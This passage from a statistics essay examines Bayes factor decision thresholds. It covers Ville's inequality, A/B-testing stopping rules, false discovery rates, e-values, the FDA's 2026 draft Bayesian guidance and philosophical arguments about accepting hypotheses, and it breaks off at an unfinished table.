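When H0 is true, the expected value of the next BF10 equals the current one. In the example, BF10 is multiplied by 4 with probability 0.2 and by 1/4 with probability 0.8, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. This makes BF10 behave like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, this can happen in at most one attempt in 20, since otherwise the game would make money on average. In general, for any positive number C,

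$$P(BF_{10} \text{ ever reaches } C \mid H_0) \le \frac{1}{C}$$

This is Ville's inequality, which gives the 5% limit on false claims mentioned earlier for a cut-off of 20. It requires only that H0 gives the data a definite probability and that H1 has a proper within-model prior, which need not be accurate. In the example, BF10 has a 1/16 probability of ever reaching 10 when H0 is true, because the first value past 10 is 16.

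Schultzberg and Frånberg apply the same argument to missed claims. If H1 is true, the probability that BF10 ever falls to 0.2 is at most 20%. This bound is weaker because it averages over the effects in the within-model prior, so it can fail for small effects. It also doesn't count experiments that reach their maximum size without a decision.

### When a threshold suits an online experiment

Schultzberg and Frånberg of Spotify argue in their August 2026 overview that a Bayes factor threshold is close to the best policy for most cost functions proposed for online experiments. Their argument requires the expected cost of each action to be a linear function of the posterior probability of H1. This always holds if the new version has either no effect or an effect of one known size.

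They check a published utility that counts the impact on customers during the test, the revenue after launch and a launch cost of 50. The best policy uses a threshold at each stage, but it launches the new version once BF10 is above about 0.42, and the threshold falls further near the deadline. The company should therefore launch even if the data slightly favour no effect. Ville's inequality then gives no useful bound on the false positive rate, because 1/0.42 is more than 1. So their claim that choosing costs and choosing error rates are largely the same thing doesn't hold at every threshold.

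The proof also doesn't fully carry over when the effect could have any size. With a prior symmetric around zero, a single threshold is exactly optimal only if the costs are symmetric too. The main text cites numerical evidence that a single threshold is close to optimal for moderately unequal costs, but according to the appendix the gap has not been quantified. A fixed launch cost is a bigger problem, because BF10 can pass 20 when the effect is too small to recover that cost, as happened with the earlier method at a BF10 of 50. The paper's check couldn't reveal this because it assumed that the effect was either zero or exactly 0.1.

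They name one popular rule as an exception. Stucchio (2015), in *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, defines the loss from choosing version A as the amount by which B is better, or zero if it isn't. The test stops when the expected loss from choosing one of the versions falls below a tolerance, which should be too small for anyone to mind losing. In his example, a company that doesn't care about a change of 0.2% sets the tolerance to 0.002.

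Schultzberg and Frånberg attribute the exception to the shape of this loss, since the average of "the difference or zero, whichever is larger" isn't linear in the expected effect. I think the stopping rule matters more. Stucchio's loss is a regret, and as with the German bank loans, minimising expected regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected profit, which is linear in the expected effect. The difference comes from the stopping rule's tolerance, which ignores both the cost of more data and any cost of launching.

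### The simulations

In their first simulation, Schultzberg and Frånberg compare the rules when the new version has no effect and when it has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They check the data after every 50 users per version, up to 5,000.

| Stopping rule | Launches a version with no effect | Stops in time if the effect is 0.2 | Average users per version when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the new version is better exceeds 0.95 (flat prior) | 30.3% | 100% | 185 |
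| Expected loss below 0.02 (flat prior) | 49.9% | 95.4% | 85 |
| BF10 above 20 (normal prior) | 1.9% | 100% | 502 |

The first rule is the same as repeatedly checking a one-sided 5% test. The second launches whichever version is ahead once the estimate is precise enough, so it launches a useless version half the time. The Bayes factor rule's rate of false launches stayed between 1.6% and 1.9% across different prior widths. The third rule needs six times as many users as the second, so which rule is best depends on the price of users and the cost of a false launch.

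Another simulation, with up to 1,000 users per version, compared the Bayes factor rule with a group sequential test, a classical method that divides a 5% false-positive rate between planned looks at the data. With 14 looks, the group sequential test detected 99.6% of real effects, against 94.1% for the Bayes factor rule. The comparison is uneven because the group sequential test also led to the launch of 5.1% of useless versions, against 1.1%. The Bayes factor rule finds strong effects quickly but tends to miss marginal ones, because the number of standard errors the estimate must reach rises as data accumulate.

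The last simulation measures regret, which is the size of the effect whenever the decision is wrong, plus a fixed cost for each launch. Here 70% of new versions have no effect. When launches have no cost, the expected-loss rule has the lowest regret. The authors credit this partly to its speed, but their measure doesn't count the amount of data used, so speed can't be the reason. The rule does well because it never holds back a version that is ahead. Once a launch costs about 2% of the size of a typical real effect, launching when BF10 exceeds 2 gives lower regret. At higher launch costs, a threshold of 20 and the group sequential test give lower regret still.

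### False discoveries and priors from past experiments

Ville's inequality limits how often useless versions get launched. A company may care more about the false discovery rate, which *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power* (2023) defines as the expected proportion of discoveries that are false across a group of tests. It depends on how many of the ideas are any good. If a share p of new versions have a real effect, the tests detect a share 1 − β of those, and they wrongly pass a share α of the rest, then

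$$\text{false discovery rate} \approx \frac{(1-p)\,\alpha}{(1-p)\,\alpha + p\,(1-\beta)}$$

With p = 0.3, α = 0.05 and a detection rate of 85%, about 12% of discoveries are false. Rates in practice seem to be higher. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that in 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, about 70% of the effects were truly zero and 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

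Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimate that about 73% of experimenters stop just when a positive effect reaches 90% confidence, and that this raises the false discovery rate from 33% to 40%. They also estimate that a company loses an expected improvement of 1.95% if a false discovery makes it stop looking for better versions. That is larger than about three quarters of the improvements in their data. A company could use an estimate like this as the loss from a false claim.

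If a company estimates from past experiments that the prior probability of H1 is 0.3, it launches under Schultzberg and Frånberg's rule when 0.7 + 0.3 × BF10 exceeds 20, which requires a BF10 above about 64. The posterior probability of H0 is then below 3.5%. But the false discovery rate in their simulation was about 13%, because each experiment measured ten outcomes and the company launched if any one of them passed.

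In the simulations, 30 to 50 representative experiments gave nearly the same error rates as knowing the true prior, though the authors recommend about 200. When the record contained only significant results, the estimate of p rose to nearly 1, and experiments with no real effect led to a launch about 20% of the time, compared with 6.8% under the true prior. Adding more experiments from the same biased record didn't help. Combining two programmes with different success rates raised this false launch rate to about 10%.

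Ng and Imbens report that a prior fitted to past experiments at Amazon raised the share of marginally significant results by 38% in a survey of more than 70 experiments. That increase doesn't show that the company made better decisions. They also found that the prior reduced estimation errors in 20 experiments with randomly shuffled treatment labels, but shuffling makes the true effect zero, which favours any prior that pulls estimates towards zero.

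### When stopping at 10 comes close

*Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) describes designs that stop collecting data at fixed Bayes factor thresholds, such as the conventional 10 and 1/10. Heesen's formula shows which costs justify a given pair of thresholds. The table is for the example in which observations are right 80% of the time, the prior odds are even and both errors are equally bad.

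| Cost of an error, in observations | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Up to 3.3 | Collect no data |
| 3.3 to 14 | Stop at a BF10 of 4 or 1/4 |
| 14 to 44 | Stop at 16 or 1/16 |
| 44 to 154 | Stop at 64 or 1/64 |
| 154 to 584 | Stop at 256 or 1/256 |

Someone who plans to stop collecting data at a Bayes factor of 10 or 1/10 actually stops at 16 or 1/16, which is the best policy if an error is as bad as collecting between 14 and 44 observations. If an error is as bad as 100 observations, this policy has an expected total loss, from observations and errors together, of 8.8 observations, compared with 6.4 for the best policy. If an error is as bad as 1,000 observations, the expected losses are 62 and 9.3.

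Observations in real studies are often much weaker. If each is right only 55% of the time, stopping at a Bayes factor of 10 is best when an error costs between about 725 and 857 observations, and it takes 100 observations on average. So the conventional threshold is best when an error costs roughly eight times as much as the data the experiment is expected to use. If an error costs three times as much as that, or a third as much, stopping at 10 makes the expected total cost about 30% higher than the minimum. If it costs ten times as much or a tenth as much, the expected total cost is between two and a half and three times the minimum.

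A test of two button colours may well fall in this range. A trial of a treatment that millions of people will take probably doesn't, and its threshold should be far above 10.

The convention also assumes even prior odds. With prior odds of 1 to 10 for H1 against H0 and the same costs, the thresholds on BF10 become 100 and 1. BF10 is 1 before any data are collected, so the researcher should act on H0 without running the experiment.

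## Checking how the rule performs over many data sets

Minimising posterior expected loss gives the best action for the data at hand, but it doesn't show how often the rule will lead to a false claim or how much utility to expect from a future study. Researchers can estimate both by simulation, which can also expose errors in the Bayes factors.

### Simulating a decision rule

The simulation starts like the simulation-based calibration described earlier. The researcher picks a model according to the prior odds, draws parameters from its prior, simulates a data set and computes the Bayes factor. The researcher then applies the decision rule and records the utility of the chosen action, given the model that produced the data.

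After several hundred rounds, the average of the recorded utilities estimates the rule's expected utility. Schad and colleagues did this with 498 data sets, 245 from H0 and 253 from H1, and their first set of utilities (10 for a true claim, 5 for a true rejection, −5 for a missed claim and −50 for a false one). Choosing the more probable model led to 23 false claims, 222 true rejections, 170 true claims and 83 missed claims, so the average utility was

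$$\frac{23(-50) + 222(5) + 170(10) + 83(-5)}{498} = 2.50$$

The table compares this rule with three others. The figures for the 5% test and the threshold of 7 are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Claim an effect when | False claims (out of 245) | True claims (out of 253) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 is more probable than H0 | 23 | 170 | 2.50 |
| p is below 0.05 | 7 | 149 | 3.6 |
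| BF10 is at least 10 | 0 | 121 | 3.56 |
| BF10 is at least 7 | 0 | 132 | 3.9 |

Schad and colleagues tried many thresholds and found that 7 gave the highest average utility. But with these utilities and even prior odds, the exact threshold is 3.67, so 7 is almost twice as high as it should be.

The main reason is probably that 498 data sets are too few. In the earlier example with 16 measurements and a mean of either 0 or 0.5, the exact expected utility is 1.9 for a threshold of 1, 3.4 for 3.67, 3.2 for 7 and 2.9 for 10. The utilities for 3.67 and 7 differ by only 0.25 before rounding. In a simulation with 498 data sets, about 31 from H1 and 6 from H0 would have a Bayes factor between these two thresholds. A claim adds 15 points for each data set from H1 and subtracts 55 for each one from H0, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the simulation happens to produce 4 or 9 such data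 sets from H0. The standard error of the difference is about 0.32, and the threshold of 7 would score higher in roughly one simulation in five. It would take about 3,400 data sets to make the difference twice its standard error.

Errors in the estimated Bayes factors can also move the best threshold. If the software doubled every Bayes factor, the best threshold on the reported values would be 7.3. A consistent error of that size is unlikely here, because it would have pushed the average posterior probability of H1 well above 50%, and the average in these simulations was 49.9%. Smaller or less regular errors could still have contributed.

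The utilities and the prior odds already determine the threshold, so a simulation is a poor way to find it but a better way to test the software that computes the Bayes factors. If the best threshold in a simulation with many thousands of data sets is still far from the exact one, the researcher should distrust the Bayes factors.

Schad and colleagues use "false discovery rate" for the share of H0 data sets that led to a claim, but this is the false-positive rate. For the first rule, the false-positive rate is 23/245, or 9%. The false discovery rate is the share of claims that are false, which is 23/193, or 12%. The two are close here only because half of the simulated hypotheses were true.

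### How much the Bayes factor varies

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and many people each flip it 20 times and compute BF10 for "biased" against "fair". About 41% of them will get a BF10 above 10, and about 21% will get one below 1, which favours the fair coin. The middle half of the BF10 values runs from 1.3 to 10.3.

Jenkins and Peacock (2010), in *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, show that the Bayes factor normally varies when an experiment is repeated. Its logarithm depends mostly on how much better one model fits than the other, and noise in the measurements directly affects that difference. Jenkins and Peacock expect the natural logarithm to vary by about 1 between repetitions of a typical experiment, so the Bayes factor itself often changes by a factor of 2 or 3.

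They then ask how a fixed threshold performs. Astronomers often call a Bayes factor decisive when its natural logarithm reaches 5, which is a Bayes factor of about 148. In one of their examples, where H1 gives the effect a normal prior centred on zero, this threshold produces a false positive about twice in 10,000 experiments but detects a real effect only about one time in five. In a more extreme example, a single measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. The measurement has to exceed 5.5 to reach the threshold, which happens only about three times in a million even if the mean is 1. If someone did observe 5.5, the sensible conclusion would be that both hypotheses are probably wrong.

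The same thing happens in real experiments. Schad and colleagues compared ten reading-time studies. All ten estimated an effect in the expected direction, but only one gave a BF10 above 3 with any of the priors centred on zero.

Jenkins and Peacock conclude that it may not be sensible to accept or reject a model only because its Bayes factor reaches some value. They add that someone deciding whether to build a factory or launch an observatory needs to know the Bayes factor's distribution as well as its value. I agree for planning studies, because a team that knows its study has a one-in-five chance of detecting a real effect should enlarge the study or not run it.

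The case for checking the rule over many data sets is weaker once the data are in. The posterior probability already allows for the noise in the measurements, and results other people might have got don't change which action has the lowest expected loss. For example, a person who gets 13 heads in 20 flips of the biased coin will keep using it. That is a mistake, but no better rule was available to someone with that prior and those flips. The variation between repetitions mostly shows that the experiment was too small.

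It also shows how accurately software needs to compute a Bayes factor. Jenkins and Peacock see no point in computing one more accurately than to within a factor of 2. With a threshold of 3.67, an error of that size can change the decision only if the true Bayes factor is between about 1.8 and 7.3.

### Capping the false-positive rate

Minimising expected loss doesn't guarantee that a procedure will rarely produce a false positive when there is no effect, and many statisticians, journals and regulators want that guarantee.

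In the earlier example of a cheap, safe therapy for a serious disease, a needless treatment had a loss of 1 and a missed one had a loss of 20, so doctors with even prior odds should give the therapy if BF10 is above 0.05. Suppose the trial has 16 measurements, and the therapy's effect is either 0 or 0.5 standard deviations. If the therapy is useless, the doctors will adopt it 69% of the time. If it works, they will fail to adopt it 0.6% of the time. The expected loss is 0.41.

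If a regulator requires a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%, BF10 must exceed 6.8, and the doctors will miss a working therapy 48% of the time. The expected loss rises to 4.85, nearly twelve times as much.

Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026) prove in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that a Bayesian can meet a limit on the average loss from false claims by multiplying the cost of false claims by a suitable factor and then minimising expected loss as usual. In this example, the regulator's limit has the same effect as raising the cost of a needless treatment from 1 to 136. Someone who thinks a needless treatment is nearly harmless has no reason to make that change.

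The regulator can reply that the even prior odds may be wrong. If fewer than about 6.5% of such therapies work, the capped rule has a lower average loss than the rule based on even odds. A drug company that chooses its own prior has an incentive to choose an optimistic one, and a cap on the false-positive rate limits the resulting harm without requiring agreement on a prior. The cap makes most sense when the person who supplies the prior gains from a positive result, and much less sense for a hospital deciding about its own patients.

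### Losses chosen after seeing the data

A classical test guarantees its error rate only if the researcher fixes the significance level in advance. Chugg and colleagues give the example of an epidemiologist who rejects H0 at the 1% level if p is 0.01 and at the 5% level if p is 0.05. If she would reject H0 in this way for any p up to 0.10, her real false-positive rate is 10%.

People often learn what is at stake only after a study ends. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines a vaccine trial whose planners meant to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the result was positive. But the result is much stronger than expected and the virus is spreading faster, so they now consider vaccinating everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, the losses are 20 for the first plan, 100 for the second and 500 for the third, and the planners want their average loss in that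 case to be at most 1.

An obvious rule is to multiply the p-value by the loss of each plan and choose the most ambitious plan for which the product is at most 1. The planners would then vaccinate people over 60 if p is at most 0.05, people over 40 if it is at most 0.01, and everyone if it is at most 0.002. If the vaccine doesn't work, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average loss is

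$$0.04 \times 20 + 0.008 \times 100 + 0.002 \times 500 = 2.6$$

This is well above the limit of 1. Each additional plan with five times the previous plan's loss would add another 0.8, so the average loss has no upper bound.

Grünwald's solution uses e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and that averages at most 1 under every distribution included in H0. If H0 is a single distribution, BF10 is an e-value. In the coin example, BF10 is 1/21 divided by the probability of the observed count under the fair coin. To average it under the fair coin, we multiply each of the 21 possible values by that same probability and add them up, which gives 21 × 1/21 = 1. (Ville's inequality depends on the same fact.)

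The planners now choose the most ambitious plan whose loss is no larger than the e-value. They need an e-value of 20 to vaccinate people over 60, 100 for people over 40, and 500 for everyone. If the vaccine is useless, the e-value averages at most 1, and since their loss never exceeds the e-value, their average loss is at most 1 too. This holds no matter how many plans there are or who proposes them after seeing the data. Grünwald also proves that any rule with this guarantee must be based on an e-value if it can't be improved without losing the guarantee.

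The guarantee requires stronger evidence and wider confidence intervals. In 20 coin flips, 15 heads are enough for a p-value below 0.05, but a BF10 above 20 requires 17. In a standard problem about a normal mean, Grünwald finds that confidence intervals based on e-values are about 1.4 times as wide as the usual ones. He also warns that statisticians began developing e-values systematically only in 2019, so many common problems still lack good ones.

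Chugg and colleagues prove that minimising posterior expected loss remains the best policy, on average over the prior and the data, even if someone picks the loss function after seeing the data, because the posterior probabilities don't depend on the losses. The proof assumes that the choice of losses depends only on the data. If the person choosing the losses also knows something that isn't in the data, such as the result of an unpublished trial, then their choice is itself evidence, and the posterior should take it into account.

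According to Chugg and colleagues, the Bayesian gives up a guarantee about false positives that doesn't depend on the prior. Comparing the two rules for a single plan shows how much this matters. Let ℓ be the limit on the average loss when H0 is true.

$$\text{e-value rule: } BF_{10} \ge \frac{L_F}{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{Bayes rule: } BF_{10} > \frac{L_F}{L_M \times \text{prior odds}}$$

The rules are the same if ℓ equals the loss from a missed claim times the prior odds. So a Bayesian who compares H1 with a single-distribution H0 has a limit on the average loss from false claims, but the limit depends on the prior. In Grünwald's example, the loss from doing nothing is 1 if the vaccine works, so with even prior odds the limit is 1, the same as his. This is still true with several plans, even if someone proposes them late. With prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the vaccine, the limit is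 10. For the cheap therapy it is 20, which gives no protection because the loss from a needless treatment is only 1.

The planners who use e-values still have to choose ℓ. If they set it at 1, they are acting like Bayesians for whom the loss from a missed claim times the prior odds is 1. A fixed threshold hides the same kind of assumption, and the Lindley–Savage argument suggests why it is hard to avoid. But ℓ is the average loss that someone will tolerate if the vaccine is useless, and a committee may find it easier to agree on that than on a prior. I think the e-value rule is a reasonable choice for a committee that has to answer to people with very different priors.

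### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new drugs in the United States, published a draft in January 2026 on how companies may use Bayesian methods in the main analysis of a clinical trial. The draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), isn't binding, and the agency asked for public comments by 13 March, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026).

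In the draft, a Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

$$P(d > a \mid D) > c$$

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The draft describes three ways to choose a and c:

- The company can calibrate them so that the false-positive rate is no more than a fixed level, typically 2.5% in a one-sided test. The draft recommends this mainly for trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complex design, or that have little prior information.
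- If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, the company and the FDA can interpret the posterior probability directly. A probability of 0.98 that the drug works leaves a 0.02 chance that it doesn't, and they have to judge whether that is small enough.
- They can weigh benefits against risks. The simplest version sets a high enough that the benefit outweighs the drug's known harms. A more complex one considers the consequences of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one, and can "form success criteria that minimize the expected loss".

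The third option is the decision function from the earlier sections. If the losses depend only on whether d exceeds a, then c is k/(1 + k). In the aspirin example, where a is 4 heart attacks per 1,000 people, a k of 2 gives a c of 0.67. The usual standard of 2.5% corresponds to a c of 0.975 in a simple trial with a flat prior, which means a k of 39. A regulator who applies it to every drug treats approving a useless drug as 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one, whether the drug is for a mild rash or a fatal cancer.

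The first two options can disagree sharply if a company uses data from an earlier trial. Suppose that trial's estimate was 2 standard errors above zero, and a new trial of the same size is equally relevant. If the company combines the two and requires a probability of 0.975 that the drug works, the new trial's estimate only has to be 0.77 standard errors above zero. If the drug doesn't work, the new estimate will be at least that high 22% of the time. To bring that rate down to 2.5%, the company would have to raise the required probability, c, to 0.997. The new estimate would then have to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, the same as without the earlier trial. Calibrating to the false-positive rate therefore cancels the benefit of using the earlier data.

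Simulation is important under all three options, but what it should measure depends on the option the company uses. The draft notes that "false positive" has a different meaning in a Bayesian analysis, where the relevant rate is the false discovery rate. For a trial that isn't calibrated to the false-positive rate, it suggests simulating many trials and counting how many of the successes involve a drug that works.

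It also separates the analysis prior, which the company uses to analyse the data, from the design prior, which generates the simulated effects. Using several design priors, including pessimistic ones, shows how badly the rule performs if the analysis prior is wrong. In the example with 16 measurements, a researcher who assumes an effect of 0.5 and uses the threshold of 3.67 expects an average utility of 3.4. If real effects are 0.25, the average is only 0.57, but even a researcher who knew that the effect was 0.25 could do no better than 0.60. Nearly all of the drop comes from having too few measurements to detect a small effect, so collecting more data would help more than changing the rule.

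Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, says that most Bayesian trials submitted to the FDA so far have been calibrated to the false-positive rate. Utility functions have some precedent, though. AWARD-5, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, used one that combined effectiveness, safety and weight loss. Viele doubts, I think rightly, that a threshold for the posterior probability can be chosen without considering benefits and risks, since whether a 2% chance of ineffectiveness is small enough depends on them.

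He also notes that the draft is vague about how a company and the agency should agree on a prior or a loss function. Two companies with similar drugs could face different requirements because their reviewers hold different beliefs, and a new reviewer could reject a prior the previous one had accepted. A fixed false-positive rate avoids both problems, which may be why companies and regulators keep using it even where it implies a strange loss function.

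## Reporting evidence or making a decision

A drug company and the FDA have to reach a single decision, because the drug either goes on sale or doesn't. Most research ends in a paper, and its authors can report the evidence and leave the decision to readers. Many proponents of Bayes factors think authors should do this.

### The case for stopping at the Bayes factor

*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* (Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) calls the Bayes factor a "thermometer for the intensity of the evidence". A thermometer gives the same reading to someone who wants to swim and to someone who stores vaccines, and each decides separately what to do. Readers of a paper can multiply its Bayes factor by their own prior odds and compare the result with their own cost ratio, neither of which the researchers know. Morey and colleagues also separate weighing the evidence from using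 it.

Data can also keep arriving after an analysis, as in Wagenmakers and colleagues' study of whether taller candidates for US president win a larger share of the vote. Over 46 elections the correlation is 0.39 and BF10 is 6.33, or 12.6 if the analyst assumes beforehand that height can only help. With a threshold of 10, the choice between these two priors determines whether the result counts as a discovery, and the next election may change the answer. Nobody planned the sample size, so there is no obvious time to make a decision, but anyone can update the Bayes factor after each election.

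It is also hard to say what anyone would do differently if height did matter, as with many scientific questions. Jeffrey Rouder, Julia Haaf and Joachim Vandekerckhove argued in 2018 that whether to test a hypothesis or estimate an effect depends on the analyst's goals, and they showed how to combine the two. They multiply the estimate under H1 by the posterior probability of H1, so readers with different prior odds get different overall estimates from the same Bayes factor.

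Schad and colleagues go further and write that making no decision is often best, because decisions vary with the noise in the data. In 500 data sets simulated from the design of their reading-time study, the true hypothesis received an average posterior probability of only 54%. With their first set of utilities, a Bayes factor threshold of 5 did best in the simulation, and the real data exceeded it with a Bayes factor of about 6.5. Yet using this threshold led to claims of an effect in 4% of the simulated data sets that had one and in 3% of those that didn't, so about 43% of the claims were false.

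That is a good reason to distrust a claim based on this design, but the figure looks wrong. If the Bayes factors are correct, a value above 5 must be at least five times as common under H1 as under H0. With a true-claim rate of 4%, the false-claim rate can therefore be at most 0.8%. Only about 17 of the simulated data sets led to a claim, so chance may explain some of the excess, and errors in the computed Bayes factors may explain the rest.

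### Publishing is an action

Critics reply that scientists make decisions all the time, such as when to stop collecting data, whether to write up a result and whether to run a follow-up. Funders also decide which studies to pay for, and editors decide which to publish.

Wagenmakers and colleagues give an example that supports this reply. A memory researcher plans to test 40 children with severe epilepsy, using electrodes inside the skull. If the evidence is compelling after 20 children, she can stop and spare the others. If it is still unclear after 40, she can continue. But to decide which Bayes factor counts as compelling, she has to weigh costs and benefits, such as the burden on the children and the value of a clear answer.

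Decisions about publishing also affect the evidence other people see. Suppose three people each flip the same coin 20 times and get 15, 10 and 10 heads. The person with 15 heads publishes a BF10 of 3.2 in favour of bias, and the other two don't publish. All 60 flips together favour the fair coin by a factor of 2.7. A reader who correctly uses the published Bayes factor will still end up further from the truth than one who saw all the data.

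Verbal labels also reintroduce a threshold. An author who calls a BF10 of 9 "moderate" and a BF10 of 11 "strong" has applied a cut-off at 10, and a reader who remembers only the label relies on the same cut-off. Schad and colleagues suggest that research communities could agree on utilities, which editors could then use to choose between riskier and more conservative publication standards. This would at least make the costs explicit, although utilities are hard to set for basic research.

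Defenders of evidence-only reporting can accept most of this. Editors and funders do make decisions, but authors don't have to make those decisions for them. The reply mainly shows that authors should publish their results whatever the Bayes factor, and should disclose their own decisions, such as when to stop collecting data.

A recent dispute in epidemiology concerns a 2014 paper whose title stated that changes in the food supply of paternal grandmothers had influenced deaths from cardiovascular disease among their granddaughters. That comparison was statistically significant, but seven others in the same table were not. Sander Greenland and Albert Hofman argued that anyone who makes a conclusive statement implicitly believes that being wrong would cost less than being inconclusive. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Authors’ reply to ‘Multiple comparisons controversies are about context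 and costs’*, answered that their question was what to believe, and that the answer shouldn't depend on the political or medical consequences of declaring it.

They are right that a 0.6 probability that the effect exists doesn't change because someone would find the effect inconvenient. But they also write that it is rational to believe in an effect when its posterior probability is above 0.5, which is a decision rule. This rule suits someone who considers the two errors equally bad and can't suspend judgement. Greenland and Hofman's point applies to the step from a probability of 0.6 to believing in the effect, and to the title of the 2014 paper.

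### What authors do with their Bayes factors

Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022), in *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*, checked how psychologists use Bayes factors. A Google Scholar search in November 2020 returned 408 references. After removing methodological papers, work from other fields and various other items, they had 73 psychology papers that used a Bayes factor to test a null hypothesis. They read ten closely, listed eight questionable practices and then looked for each one in all 73.

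| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Did not mention or justify the within-model prior | 51 (70%) |
| Presented evidence for a hypothesis without mentioning its rival | 44 (60%) |
| Stated flatly that there is, or isn't, an effect | 41 (56%) |
| Did not specify the hypotheses | 18 (25%) |
| Used the Bayes factor as if it were the posterior odds | 13 (18%) |
| Treated the Bayes factor as a measure of effect size | 9 (12%) |
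| Defined the Bayes factor as the posterior odds | 3 (4%) |
| Tested a different hypothesis from the one in the text | 2 (3%) |

The sample isn't random, because Wong and colleagues added the phrase "Bayesian test" to their search to cut about 13,000 results to a manageable number. Some of the practices are omissions, and an author who leaves out the prior to save space may understand it. Still, more than half of the papers stated an unqualified conclusion using a method that its advocates promote for grading evidence.

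One paper reported a Bayes factor of 5.88 in favour of no correlation and concluded that the null hypothesis was about six times more likely than the alternative. That is true only if the prior odds were even. A reader who began with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a correlation should still favour a correlation, at odds of 1.7 to 1.

Wong and colleagues then surveyed 108 people, including psychologists, methodology experts and applied researchers from other fields, and also found misunderstandings among them. They were most concerned about people who read the Bayes factor as posterior odds and people who overlook that it only compares two hypotheses. The first misreading is a problem for evidence-only reporting, which depends on readers supplying their own prior odds. A reader who takes a Bayes factor of 6 to mean "six times more likely" has assumed even prior odds without noticing.

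### Whether scientists accept hypotheses at all

Philosophers had a version of this argument in the 1950s and 1960s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, he wrote, so scientists who accept hypotheses have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

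Rudner's argument fits the title of the grandmother paper well. The title accepts a hypothesis, which required judging the evidence sufficient, so it is fair to ask how serious a mistake was thought to be. The argument fits a paper that reports only a Bayes factor less well, because such a paper doesn't accept any hypothesis about the effect.

Richard Jeffrey (a different person from Harold Jeffreys) argued in 1956 that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that other people use those probabilities to make decisions. He pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. For example, we need to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals, so no single standard for accepting that hypothesis can be right for every decision.

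Jeffrey's view suits publication because one paper has many readers. It also has modern company. Manski asks why scientists should choose one hypothesis when several fit the data, and shows how a government can compare policies without accepting any one theory. (Unlike Jeffrey, he doesn't require a probability for each theory.)

Rudner had anticipated this argument, saying that a scientist who assigns a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Taken literally, this isn't very convincing, since people can report a probability while admitting that it is rough. But researchers do accept many things when they calculate a Bayes factor, including a model, a prior and the quality of the computation. When repeated runs of their analysis gave slightly different Bayes factors, Schad and colleagues judged the estimate "stable enough for our current purposes". A regulator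 with other purposes might have wanted more runs. So even if scientists leave the final verdict out of a paper, as Jeffrey wanted, they still have to make some judgements about what is good enough.

Isaac Levi took a third position, which he developed most fully in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought the relevant values were purely epistemic. Scientists want true answers and they want informative ones. In a simple version for two hypotheses, an answer scores 1 if it is true, plus q times the share of the possibilities that it rules out, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses boldness. Suspending judgement is never wrong and rules out nothing, so it scores 1. Accepting H1 rules out half of the possibilities, so its expected score is P(H1 | D) + q/2. A scientist should therefore accept H1 when

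$$P(H_1 \mid D) > 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

With even prior odds, a Bayes factor threshold of 10 corresponds to a q of 0.18. This is probably the best argument for a fixed threshold in basic research, though it fixes the cut-off on the posterior probability rather than the Bayes factor.

In *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, Kyburg (1977) called expected epistemic utility "a snare and a delusion", at least for choosing between two hypotheses. His example is an insect that can breed only once. Breeding it with strain A produces a particular trait 90% of the time if H1 is true and never if H0 is true. Breeding it with strain C points to the right hypothesis 95% of the time, whichever is true. With even prior odds, both experiments lead to a wrong conclusion 5% of the time, so someone who counts one unit of loss per error should be indifferent between them. Kyburg thought scientists would normally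 prefer strain A, because it can settle the question.

The example refutes utilities that count only errors, but Levi's scheme also gives a value to suspending judgement. If q is 0.15, the scientist accepts a hypothesis only if its probability is above 0.925. Strain A settles the question 45% of the time, for a score of 1.075. Otherwise it leaves H0 at 0.91, and the scientist suspends judgement for a score of 1. Strain A's expected score is therefore 1.034. Strain C always leaves one hypothesis at 0.95, for an expected score of 1.025. Levi's scientist should therefore choose strain A, as Kyburg would.

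Levi's rule is harder to defend for publication. It sets the same standard for a paper that links a vaccine to a disease as for a paper on reading times, because it doesn't count harm to readers. That may be right for what the author privately believes, but an author who knows that people will act on the title has a reason to demand more evidence before writing it, as Rudner said.

### Three readers of one Bayes factor

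Suppose a paper reports that a short walk before a lesson raises pupils' test scores, with a BF10 of 6. Under H1, the estimated gain is 5 points.

A graduate student is deciding whether to build her next experiment on the effect. Wasting the experiment would be as bad as passing up a good one, and she has no view on whether the effect is real. A textbook author is deciding whether to present the effect as established. His utilities are the first set from Schad and colleagues, and he thinks most effects like this one don't hold up. A teacher could start the walks tomorrow at almost no cost but is very doubtful that they work.

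| | Student | Textbook author | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
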